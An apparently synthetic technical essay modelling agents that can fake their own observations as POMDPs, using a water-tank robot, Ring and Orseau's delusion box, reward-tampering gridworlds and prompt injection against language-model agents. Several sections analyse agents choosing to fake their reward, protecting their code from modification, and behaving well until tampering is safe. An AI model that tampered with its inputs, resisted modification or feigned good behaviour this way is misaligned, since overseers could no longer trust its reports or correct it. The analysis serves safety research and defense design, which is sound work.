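# Specifying goals for AI agents that can fake their own inputs: the partially observable decision-process approach

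## What a POMDP is and what a goal in it can depend on

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must act in a world it cannot see directly. At each step, the world is in some hidden state. The agent receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, which depends on the state but may be wrong or ambiguous. It then chooses an action, which may change the state. Because the agent cannot observe the state itself, it works from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Engineers have used POMDPs for tasks including robot navigation, machine maintenance and aircraft collision avoidance.

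The mathematics of POMDPs is older than its use in artificial intelligence. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated the case with a discrete set of states, and the theory then developed in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, proposed it to AI researchers as a formal basis for planning. Their fuller account, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), starts with a robot finding its way around an office building. Sometimes the robot tries to move and stays where it is, and sometimes a corridor looks like a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. To represent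 this, it needs a separate probability for each place, because a single best guess with a margin of error cannot express it.

### The parts of the model

Kaelbling and colleagues build the POMDP on a simpler model, the Markov decision process, in which the agent always sees the state. That simpler model has four parts:

- $S$, the set of states;
- $A$, the set of actions;
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
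- $R(s,a)$, the reward, a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The POMDP adds a set of observations, $\Omega$, and an observation model, $O(s',a,o)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The agent tries to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^{10}$. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the agent runs forever. The expected discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted sum for a run that has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step.

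For example, a robot has to fill a water tank. The numbers here are illustrative. There are two hidden states, full and empty, and two actions, running the pump and waiting. Waiting leaves the tank as it is. A sensor reads "full" with probability 0.9 if the tank is full and 0.1 if it is empty. The reward is 1 for every step on which the tank is full and 0 otherwise.

### From readings to a belief

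Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the agent gives to state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes's rule yields the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is the probability of each state after the action, computed from the old belief. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the reading. The denominator is the same for every state and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

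Suppose the robot starts at 0.5 for "full", waits, and gets a "full" reading. Waiting changes nothing, so the sum is still 0.5, and

$$b'(\text{full}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

A second "full" reading raises the robot's probability that the tank is full to $0.81/0.82$, or 0.988. Each "full" reading multiplies the odds of a full tank by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1 to 81:1, and each "empty" reading divides them by nine, so one of each returns the probability to 0.5.

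The step from 0.9 to 0.988 treats the second reading as new evidence. This is valid in the model because each reading depends only on the current state and the last action, so one error does not make the next more likely. A float that sticks would repeat its error, and its second reading would add no information. A designer who worries about a sticking float, or about a button that fakes the reading, has to include in the hidden state whether the float is stuck or the button has been pressed.

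Even an observation that seems uninformative can change an agent's belief. In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a row of four cells, the third of which is the goal. It can recognise the goal, but the other three cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way, and a robot that runs into the wall at either end stays put. At first the robot assigns a probability of one third to each non-goal cell. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. A move east from the second cell would very probably have reached the goal, so not seeing the goal makes it less likely that the robot was there and more likely that it is at the east end.

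### Why the belief can stand in for the history

An agent can plan using only its belief, which does not grow, instead of its history, the full record of its actions and observations, which grows without limit. For example, if one step of pumping fills an empty tank with probability 0.8, a robot that starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tank is full and runs the pump reaches $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ before it looks at the sensor. Another robot that also starts at 0.5, but waits and sees one "full" reading, reaches 0.9 too. If both now see "full", both move to 0.988. Knowing their different histories would not improve either robot's forecast of the tank or the sensor. In statistical terms, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so planning in a POMDP becomes planning in an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs.

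All this holds only if the model is right. Suppose the sensor has a fault and reads "full" half the time when the tank is empty. Two "full" readings then justify a belief of about 0.76, but a robot using the old observation model stores 0.988. If the robot has kept only the belief, it can't correct the figure when it learns of the fault, because 0.988 could have come from two readings or from one reading and some pumping. It needs the history to recalculate the belief.

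Agents that learn their model as they go face this all the time. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* that such an agent cannot calculate its belief accurately, because the update formula uses the probabilities it is still estimating. Their algorithm alternates between phases of exploring and phases of exploiting what it has learned, and recalibrates the belief with the latest estimates at the start of each exploiting phase.

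The belief also gives the agent a way to score an action without knowing the state. It averages the reward over the states:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

For the tank, the expected reward for the current step is the probability of "full", so it rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.988 as the readings come in, although the water has not moved. Kaelbling and colleagues noticed that this looks odd, because the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that a belief computed from a correct model matches the true frequencies of the states, so averaging the reward over that belief gives the true expected reward.

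If the robot's belief that the tank is full is 0.5, it expects a "full" reading half the time, which would raise the belief to 0.9, and an "empty" reading half the time, which would lower it to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so a robot with a correct model cannot expect to raise its belief by looking. Looking does help it choose a better next action, such as running the pump only when the tank is probably empty. The argument no longer holds if the model is wrong or the robot can alter it.

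### Does the agent receive its reward?

In the definition above, the reward is a function of the hidden state and the action, and the observation does not include it. The tank robot earns 1 for a full tank but does not observe this reward. Xiong and colleagues point out that an agent that does not know the state does not know its reward either, so the usual assumption is that its actions do not depend on past rewards. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, describe rewards in a POMDP as a way to rank behaviours by how well they solve the task. They add that rewards are often available while an agent trains but not once it is in use.

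In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal that usually arrives as part of its input. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a history-based version in which the environment sends the agent a percept at each step, consisting of an observation and possibly a reward. AIXI, the idealised agent that the paper generalises, maximises the total of this external reward.

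Papers use the term "POMDP" for models whose rewards depend on different things. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) calls its models POMDPs but defines the reward as a function from observations to numbers, $r: \mathcal{O} \to \mathbb{R}$. When reviewing a design, it is worth checking what the reward function takes as its argument before relying on a textbook result.

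Rewards can reveal information about the hidden state. If the tank robot received its 1 or 0 at every step, it would know whether the tank was full and would not need the sensor. *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Izadi and Precup, 2005) includes rewards in the belief update, which made planning faster and the solutions better on several standard problems. Baisero and Amato object that inferring the hidden state from rewards is generally not allowed when solving a POMDP, so an agent that does it is working on a different and easier problem.

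A reading can also be what the agent is trying to bring about. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for every "full" reading, its expected reward at belief $b$ is $0.9b + 0.1(1-b)$, or $0.1 + 0.8b$. This rises with $b$, so as long as the sensor's error rates stay fixed, a robot rewarded for readings has the same reason to run the pump as one rewarded for water. Their incentives can differ when an action can change the reading without affecting the tank.

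Defining a goal on forecasts of what the agent will observe, instead of on the hidden state, can fail even when the forecasts are perfect. Baisero and Amato prove this for predictive state representations, models that drop the hidden state and keep only the probabilities of future observations under future actions. In their example, an agent moves back and forth along a corridor of five cells and is rewarded for picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. Its observations depend on its position but not on whether it carries a load. The hidden-state model has ten states, five cells with and without the load, but there are only five independent forecasts. In any given cell, the forecasts are the same whether or not the agent is loaded, but the reward depends on the load, so the goal needs a model that represents the load.

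### Four things a goal can depend on

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger give a scheme for sorting these cases. They start from a POMDP, remove the reward and discount factor, and add a set of internal states for the agent. The result describes how the world and the agent work but not the agent's goal, which they add separately as a utility function.

The framework contains four kinds of object, joined in a loop. The environment's state produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can take any of the four as its argument:

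| The goal depends on | What the tank robot is scored on |
|---|---|
| Environment states | whether the tank is full |
| Observations | whether the sensor reads "full" |
| Internal states | the probability of "full" held in its memory |
| Actions | whether it runs the pump |

The first row is a state-based goal, since the environment's state is the hidden state of the POMDP. The second is an observation-based goal. An internal state could be anything the agent stores. One of Xu and Hubinger's examples is a bot that cares only about its inner peace. When the internal state is a belief, as in the table, the goal is belief-based.

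Goals can also combine the four. The textbook reward $R(s,a)$ depends on both the state and the action, and when Xu and Hubinger translate a POMDP into their framework, its goal becomes a function of environment states and actions. Wyeth and Hutter allow a utility for each entire history of actions and percepts, which would cover a goal such as getting three "full" readings in a row without running the pump in between.

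With a perfect sensor, the first two rows of the table give the same score at every step, because each reading corresponds to exactly one state. Xu and Hubinger remark that many toy agents are like this and could count as either type, which is one reason an agent's behaviour seldom reveals the type of its goal.

The state-based and belief-based goals are harder to tell apart, because both agents use a belief. A robot with the state-based goal uses its present model and belief to predict how probable a full tank is at the end of a plan, and rates the plan by that probability. A robot with the belief-based goal predicts the number that will be in its memory at the end and rates the plan by that number. If the model is correct and only the update formula changes the memory, the two ratings agree on average, for the same reason that looking does not raise the expected belief. The ratings differ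 if the plan is to write 1.0 into the memory and leave the pump off. The belief-based robot gives this plan the highest possible rating, while the state-based robot rates it no higher than just leaving the pump off.

Some tasks call for a goal that depends on the belief. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya, Buffet and colleagues (2010) observe that no reward on states can express an objective such as reducing uncertainty about the state. For example, an inspector whose job is to find out whether the tank is full should score equally well when the belief that it is full is 0.988 or 0.012, and badly when it is 0.5. A reward on states can't produce these scores, because its expected value is an average of the rewards for "full" and "empty", which changes linearly as the belief moves from 0 to 1. Araya and colleagues therefore let the reward be a function of the belief.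 They show that if this function is convex, as the inspector's is, then so is the value function, which gives the best total reward the agent can expect from each belief. Ordinary POMDPs also have convex value functions, and many planning methods rely on this convexity.

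## Writing the fakeable input into the model

The tank robot can get a wrong sensor reading by chance, but its model includes no way for anyone to fake one. A spoofed input is an observation that the intended link between world and sensor did not produce. Input tampering is when the agent causes a spoofed input through its own actions. A POMDP can represent both without any new mathematics.

### A button on the tank

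Give the robot a third action, pressing a button that makes the sensor read "full" on that step whatever the tank holds. Pressing affects the water no more than waiting does, so only the observation model needs a new entry:

| Action | Chance of a "full" reading, tank full | Chance of a "full" reading, tank empty |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Press the button | 1 | 1 |

A robot with a belief of 0.5 that presses the button and reads "full" calculates

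$$b'(\text{full}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.5.$$

Any other starting belief also stays unchanged, because the reading is equally likely in both states. The robot has also given up the real reading it would have got by waiting. If its observation model instead uses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for every action, one press raises its belief from 0.5 to 0.9 and a second raises it to 0.988, even if the tank is empty.

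Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give a general test for actions like this. They study an AI assistant that can obstruct what a human sees, but the test also works for a single agent. An action interferes with observation if some other action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives a more informative reading. One reading is at least as informative as another if someone who does not know the state could produce the second from the first. Pressing the button interferes because someone could replace a real tank reading with "full" but could not recover the real reading from "full". A device that swapped "full" and "empty" would not interfere, because an agent that knew about it could swap them back.

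This button works for one step. If it stayed down, the hidden state would have to include its position, as with the stuck float, and the model would have four states instead of two.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a far more flexible device, the delusion box. They split the world into an inner environment, which produces an observation $o^e_t$ at step $t$, and a box that the observation passes through on its way to the agent. The agent receives

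$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t),$$

where $d$ is a program that the agent itself supplies. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The box starts with the identity function, so an agent that never reprograms it receives its observations unaltered.

The tank's button is a delusion box with only two programs, one that passes the reading through and one that replaces it with "full". The general box can also alter part of an observation. If the observation consists of a reward and other information, the agent can set the reward to its maximum and leave the rest unchanged, so it still sees the world accurately.

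The agent doesn't know about the box at first. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign the box's existence a high enough probability for their arguments, and three of their four agents then use the box. These agents know they can fake their inputs, so the results don't cover an agent that is deceived by an input it faked.

Since $d$ can be any function from observations to observations, the definition also does not distinguish deception from useful processing. It covers both a program that sharpens a blurred image of the tank and one that adds water that isn't there.

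### A variable for the link between world and observation

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw this distinction by giving the link between the world and the observation a variable of its own. In their POMDP with modifiable inputs,

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t).$$

Here $S_t$ contains the features that matter to the task, such as the water level, and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how those features appear in the observation. The agent's actions can influence both. For the tank, $\Theta^O$ has two values, "working" and "forced", matching the two rows of the table above. The reward function is a program that computes the reward from $O_t$ alone, so an action that changes $\Theta^O$ can change the reward without changing the water level.

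They illustrate this with a gridworld, a small game on a board of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. In the basic version it sees the whole board, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In the version with tampering it sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on the diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles let it alter what it sees. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, because they follow the agent wherever it walks.

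The agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. This plan leaves the board's only real diamond where it is. An agent also needs no special equipment to fake its input. In another hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and it stops driving.

The link can also change without tampering. When an agent turns its head, a diamond moves to another part of the picture or drops out of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume an intended range of variation for $\Theta^O$, and the agent tampers only if it pushes $\Theta^O$ outside that range.

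They define the link by the task-relevant features rather than the full state of the world because of cases like a photograph held in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state hasn't changed, but the image no longer depends in the usual way on where the diamonds are.

To find the link at a given moment, they suggest, somewhat loosely, asking how the observation would respond if someone changed the feature one step earlier. For the tank, this means draining it and watching the reading, which stays at "full" if the button is down. But a robot that has merely looked away from the gauge wouldn't see a change either, so the test can't distinguish tampering from looking away. The designer has to specify which values of $\Theta^O$ are acceptable, for example that the robot may get a blank reading but never a "full" one that doesn't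 depend on the water.

Everitt and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the agent and its reward function share one observation. Sharing it somewhat weakens the incentive to tamper, since an agent that tapes over the lens loses information it may need. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one and still see clearly.

### When an outsider fakes the reading

A fault or another person can also change the link. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that an outsider has forced the sensor to "full", and otherwise it works as before. A full tank then gives a "full" reading with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$, and an empty tank with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. From a belief of 0.5, one "full" reading supports

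$$\frac{0.92}{0.92 + 0.28} \approx 0.77,$$

where the original model gives 0.9. An "empty" reading still lowers the belief to 0.1, because this outsider can only force the sensor to "full".

What a second reading is worth depends on how long the spoofing lasts. The table gives the belief of a robot that waits and sees nothing but "full" readings, under three models of the sensor:

| "Full" readings in a row | No spoofing | New 0.2 chance of spoofing at each step | 0.2 chance that the sensor is forced throughout |
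|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.71 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.60 |

In the last column, the belief that the tank is full rises and then falls. A working sensor on a full tank reads "empty" one time in ten, so it would produce twenty "full" readings in a row only about 12% of the time. A forced sensor is more likely to produce such a run, so by then its probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.80, and its readings give no information about the water. The robot can infer this only if its hidden state includes the condition of the sensor. If the model instead gives spoofing a new chance at each step, the robot can't learn about the sensor from past readings, and its belief keeps rising.

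All of this depends on the robot's assumed 0.2 chance of spoofing. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy, or has a well-calibrated prior over it, can keep calibrated beliefs even while the assistant interferes. The interference leaves the human less certain but not systematically wrong. But if the true chance of spoofing is 0.5, one "full" reading supports a belief of only 0.63, and the robot's 0.77 is too high. Overestimating the chance also does harm, because a robot that puts it at 0.9 moves from 0.5 to only 0.52 after a "full" reading and would ignore most true ones.

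A fixed probability poorly describes an opponent who chooses when to fake. In *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, Fritzen, Forney and colleagues propose a planner for such cases. They model the world as a causal network and give each actor three kinds of action. An investigation reveals a variable's value, an intervention sets it, and a misinformation action leaves it unchanged but makes another actor's later investigation return a false value. In the tank example, these would be reading the gauge, running the pump and jamming the gauge.

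Their example is the party game Mafia, in which players with secret roles vote to eliminate one another. Claiming to be the Detective does not make a player the Detective, but it may change how others vote. A player who has only noticed that confident claims often turn out true will trust a confident liar. A player who reasons about causes would ask which roles have a motive to make the claim.

The planner searches a tree of possible moves, keeps a separate record of what each actor has seen and done, and assumes that each opponent maximises its own utility. Fritzen and colleagues present the method without experiments and call it preliminary. The tree grows exponentially with the number of actions and actors, so they expect the method to be more useful for broad choices, such as whether to bluff, than for individual moves.

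### How much damage false readings do

Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, measured how faked readings affect an agent that does not know about the faking. They placed a function between the world and the agent, like a delusion box that the agent does not control, and the agent kept updating its belief as if the readings were normal. In the tank example, replacing one "full" reading with "empty" would leave the odds of a full tank wrong by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. Zhang and Zhu show that with a sensor that is right 85% of the time, one false reading can change the probability of the true state by a factor of up to 32.

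They tried three of these functions, which they call deceptive kernels. "Prob" lowers the share of correct readings, "Rand" replaces each reading with a random one, and "Oppo" always gives the false reading.

In the first test, the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Each time the agent listens, it loses 1 point and has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 20 for opening the tiger's door. In the second test, RockSample, a rover drives around a map with eight rocks, checks from a distance whether each is good, and earns a reward for sampling a good one. Its sensor is less accurate for rocks farther away.

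| | No deception | Prob | Rand | Oppo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: chance that a reading is correct | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tiger: average return | 4.90 | −3.01 | −9.96 | −20.47 |
| Tiger: safe door opened, out of 1,000 runs | 895 | 623 | 488 | 0 |
| Tiger: average number of listens | 1.33 | 1.42 | 5.20 | 1.28 |
| RockSample: average return | 23.42 | 21.34 | 15.68 | 10.04 |
| RockSample: average rocks sampled | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

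Under Rand, the Tiger agent listened about four times as often as normal. Random readings tend to cancel out, so its belief hovered around 0.5 and it kept listening despite the penalty for each listen. Under Oppo, it usually listened once and opened the wrong door. The rover under Oppo sampled no rocks and took almost the fastest route to the exit, which carries its own reward. Giving the rover's planner more simulations made very little difference, which is consistent with a fault in the observation model rather than in the search.

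Faking lowers the agent's return in two ways. It destroys information, and it causes mistakes when the agent does not know about it. We can separate the two losses by using the Tiger rewards to calculate what an informed agent would earn. Oppo destroys no information. An agent that knew about it could listen once, reverse what it heard and open the safe door every time. Its return would be 9, above the 4.90 without deception, so the whole drop to −20.47 comes from the agent's wrong model. Under Rand, an informed agent would open a door at random without listening, for an expected return of −5. So about two thirds of the drop from 4.90 to −9.96 comes from lost information and a third from the wrong model.

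Zhang and Zhu also tried giving the rover a reward of 1 for each deceptive reading, to represent the cost of deceiving it. Under Rand, the rover's average number of checks rose from 5.5 to 36.

### Planted text as a false observation

Language-model agents receive many of their observations as text, such as web pages, emails and tool outputs. Researchers usually describe these agents as POMDPs, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025). *PIPETTE* (2026) addresses prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent will read. It treats the system prompt and the user's task as trusted, and observations, which come from outside, as an untrusted "data channel".

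Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, treats planted text as a poisoned observation that moves the agent's belief away from the one the true evidence supports. His formula implies that a large enough gap between the two beliefs changes which action looks best, which is often but not always true. For example, a tank robot that has no penalty for pumping should run the pump whether its belief is 0.5 or 0.9. A reviewer should therefore check whether a false reading changes the action as well as the belief.

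Attackers can mislead an agent without planting an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes attackers who supply false or one-sided evidence and leave the agent to draw the wrong conclusion, or who block the sources it would use to check. These cases fit the POMDP well. An instruction hidden in a web page is harder to model this way, because it may change what the agent tries to do without changing what it believes about the world. One way to include it is to make the user's wishes part of the hidden state. A web page stating that the user now wants the files deleted is then a spoofed reading of those wishes, and the observation model should give it almost no weight.

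A language-model agent usually has no explicit belief to inspect. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes such agents as acting directly on their history and reports that a single informative observation can make them settle on the wrong hypothesis. Its system calculates the belief in a separate module and passes only the result to the language model. This improved returns and calibration on the Tiger problem and on a simulated network attack. But someone has to supply the module's POMDP, and if that POMDP doesn't account for planted text, a false observation will distort the calculated belief just as it did for the rover.

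Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, include the faking in the hidden state, which consists of the environment and whether someone is acting with malicious intent. A separate language model inspects material, including retrieved documents and tool output, at five points as it passes through the agent, and approves, cleans or blocks it each time. The model carries forward a written summary of possible signs of malicious intent, which stands in for the belief about the hidden state. On 43,774 attack examples, the system cut the attack success rate by a factor of 6.5 on average.

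Removing the running summary raised the attacks' success rate by 26.4 percentage points. This agrees with the last column of the spoofing table, where the robot detects the forced sensor from a run of readings but could not from any single one. Singh and colleagues also show that repeating a memoryless check at several points adds nothing if the planted material appears the same each time, much as repeated readings from a stuck float add nothing. Their system did much worse against attacks that push the agent towards a plausible but wrong tool, cutting their success rate by a factor of only 1.29.

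False observations can also keep affecting an agent after the step on which they arrive. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) points out that agents increasingly keep state, such as chat history, and that compromises accumulate in it. An agent that stores its conclusions without their sources has the same problem as the robot that kept only its belief.

### Why a better goal does not repair a missing route

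The main modelling error is to give the agent an observation model that omits its ability to fake its input. The agent then treats the faked reading as accurate, whatever its goal.

Suppose two tank robots both have the state-based goal, pumping now carries a penalty of 0.1, and each robot has one action left before the final score. Pumping raises the chance of a full tank by $0.8(1-b)$. After one "full" reading, the robot that allows for the outsider has a belief of 0.77. It pumps because the gain of 0.19 exceeds the penalty. The robot with the original observation model has a belief of 0.9 and would gain only 0.08, so it leaves the pump off. The robots act differently only because their observation models differ.

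A different goal would not help the second robot. With a belief-based goal, it would count the stored 0.9 as success, and with an observation-based goal, it would already have the reading it wanted. Emmons and colleagues say that a person "observes naively" when she acts as if nobody had interfered with her observations, for example by taking a thermometer's 37 degrees to be the temperature. By their definition, a naive observer still responds as well as possible to an assistant that does not interfere, so she can reach a wrong conclusion without making any mistake in her reasoning.

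The same goes for the robot's own button. If the robot's model omits the button, the robot may press it while exploring, read "full" and stop pumping, or even wrongly conclude that the button fills the tank. Once the model includes the button, the robot can predict that pressing it will produce a "full" reading without changing the water level. Whether it then presses the button depends on its goal.

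### Questions for a reviewer

- Which actions can change a reading while the hidden state stays the same? The observation model needs an entry for each, including indirect ones such as editing a log file or blocking a camera.
- How long does the fake last? If it outlives the step, its status belongs in the hidden state.
- Who else can cause it, and can they choose their moment? A fixed probability may do for a fault but not for an opponent.
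- Which features of the world matter to the task, and how much may their link to the observation vary? Someone has to write this range down, because the mathematics does not supply it.
- Do the agent and its reward function use the same observation? If not, the agent can fake one and keep the other.
- Is there a reading that the faker cannot reach, such as the weight of the tank? If every input can be forced, no update rule will recover the truth.
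- In a simulation, does the agent update its belief with the same observation model that generates its readings? If so, the test cannot show what happens when the agent's model is wrong.

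## Scoring the agent by what it observes

A tank robot whose model includes the button can compare pressing it with running the pump. Suppose the tank is empty, one step remains, and the robot scores 1 if the next reading is "full". Pumping costs 0.2 and fills the tank with probability 0.8, while waiting and pressing are free. The actions are then worth:

- pumping: $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.54$
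- waiting: $0.1$
- pressing: $1$

The robot presses the button even though it knows that the tank is empty and will stay empty. Giving it more time doesn't change this, because holding the button earns 1 per step, while waiting beside a full tank earns only 0.9, since the sensor reads "full" nine times in ten. With a perfect sensor, a full tank would also earn 1 per step, but the robot would first lose some reward for pumping.

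### Four agents with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked which goals would lead an agent to use the delusion box, a device that lets the agent rewrite any observation before receiving it. Their four agents all choose the action with the highest expected utility over possible futures, but they differ in what gives them utility and how they weight future steps.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
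|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, that forms part of each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, with the value halving for each step of delay | Shows itself the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that it predicts correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Avoids using it constantly |

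For the reward-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau calculate how sure it must be that the box exists. Let $P$ be that probability and $r$ the average reward it would earn honestly. If it tries the box, it expects at least $P$, because it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst nothing if it doesn't. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most $Pr + (1-P)$, which allows it a perfect reward in a world without a box. Trying the box is therefore better once

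$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The threshold is 0.67 for an honest reward of 0.5 and 0.91 for an honest reward of 0.9. Raising the reward for honest work delays use of the box but doesn't prevent it unless honest work always gets the maximum reward.

The agent may switch earlier than the formula predicts, because the calculation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about leaving it alone. For the tank robot, with an honest reward of 0.54, the formula gives a threshold of 0.68. But if pressing a button that doesn't work has the same effect as waiting, pressing is worth $P + 0.1(1-P)$, which exceeds 0.54 once $P$ is above 0.49.

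The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because each step it saves doubles the value of reaching the goal. If the honest route takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. If faking is no faster, this argument gives the agent no reason to use the box.

The prediction-seeking agent learns that the box exists before it has worked out the rest of the world. The more probable a hypothesis is initially, the fewer wrong predictions the agent makes before settling on it, and "there is a box" is more probable than any one detailed description of a world with a box. Once the agent thinks the box is more likely than not to exist, it programs the box to output something predictable and stops receiving real observations. The goal-seeking agent blinds itself in a similar way, while the reward-seeking agent needs to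 fake only its reward.

The knowledge-seeking agent has utility $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the prior probability of all the worlds consistent with its history $h$. An observation it programmed itself can't help it distinguish between worlds that contain a box, so it does better by observing the real world. A tank robot with this goal would read the gauge instead of pressing a button whose effect it knows. But it would have no reason to keep the tank full, and might drain it to see what happens. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. A designer who wants a full tank would still have to give the robot a second goal, and scoring that goal on gauge readings would again give the robot a reason to press the button.

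The formula is flawed because it rewards improbable observations regardless of why they are improbable. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that an observation can be improbable because the agent doesn't yet understand the world or because the world is random. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of simulations of such agents, includes a gridworld with a tile that emits random observations. The agent with Ring and Orseau's utility stopped exploring and watched the tile.

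An agent rewarded for information gain, the reduction in its uncertainty about which world it is in, ignored the noisy tile. On an ordinary map with one random reward dispenser, it explored 98.8% of the tiles in 200 steps, while the agent with Ring and Orseau's utility explored 86.9%. Ring and Orseau's argument for the knowledge-seeking agent assumes deterministic worlds. A box that could generate random numbers would presumably attract that agent as the noisy tile did.

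Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. They write the arguments formally, but Hibbard, who proposed the alternative of basing utility on an inferred model of the world, notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that they are incomplete as proofs. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect that a version still learning its environment would behave similarly, but they don't show this.

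### Protecting access to the box

So far nothing could stop the agent from using the box. Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the reward-seeking agent either keeps its original program or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. With the box, the agent gets a reward of 1 on each step when its code is intact and 0 otherwise. An agent whose only goal is to preserve its code has the same utility, so the two behave identically.

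This depends on the reward-seeking agent still seeing the world while it fakes its reward, because it has to notice threats. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice because it needs information to stay safe, but new information causes prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might first look for somewhere safe and use the box there, or it might pursue the real goal.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to an agent that can't tamper yet but expects to be able to later. A reward maximiser would have reason to preserve itself, gain control over its surroundings and behave well until tampering is safe. Its good behaviour before that point would be poor evidence about its goal. The argument applies to an agent that plans to maximise future reward, and a system trained with rewards may not do that.

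### What the agent loses by faking its input

Everitt and colleagues say that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal, one it pursues as a means to reward, of tampering with the input to its reward function. They draw the agent's situation as a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from its actions, through the link between world and observation, to its reward. The agent can have this goal only if such a path exists, but a path does not guarantee the goal, since an action might have no useful effect along it.

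The diagram also has a path from observations through later actions to later rewards, because an agent that corrupts its observations may act worse afterwards. Suppose the tank robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the tank being full. It takes one reading and has one chance to pump. An inspector then opens the tank and gives a reward of 1 if there is water in it. The button can't affect the inspector.

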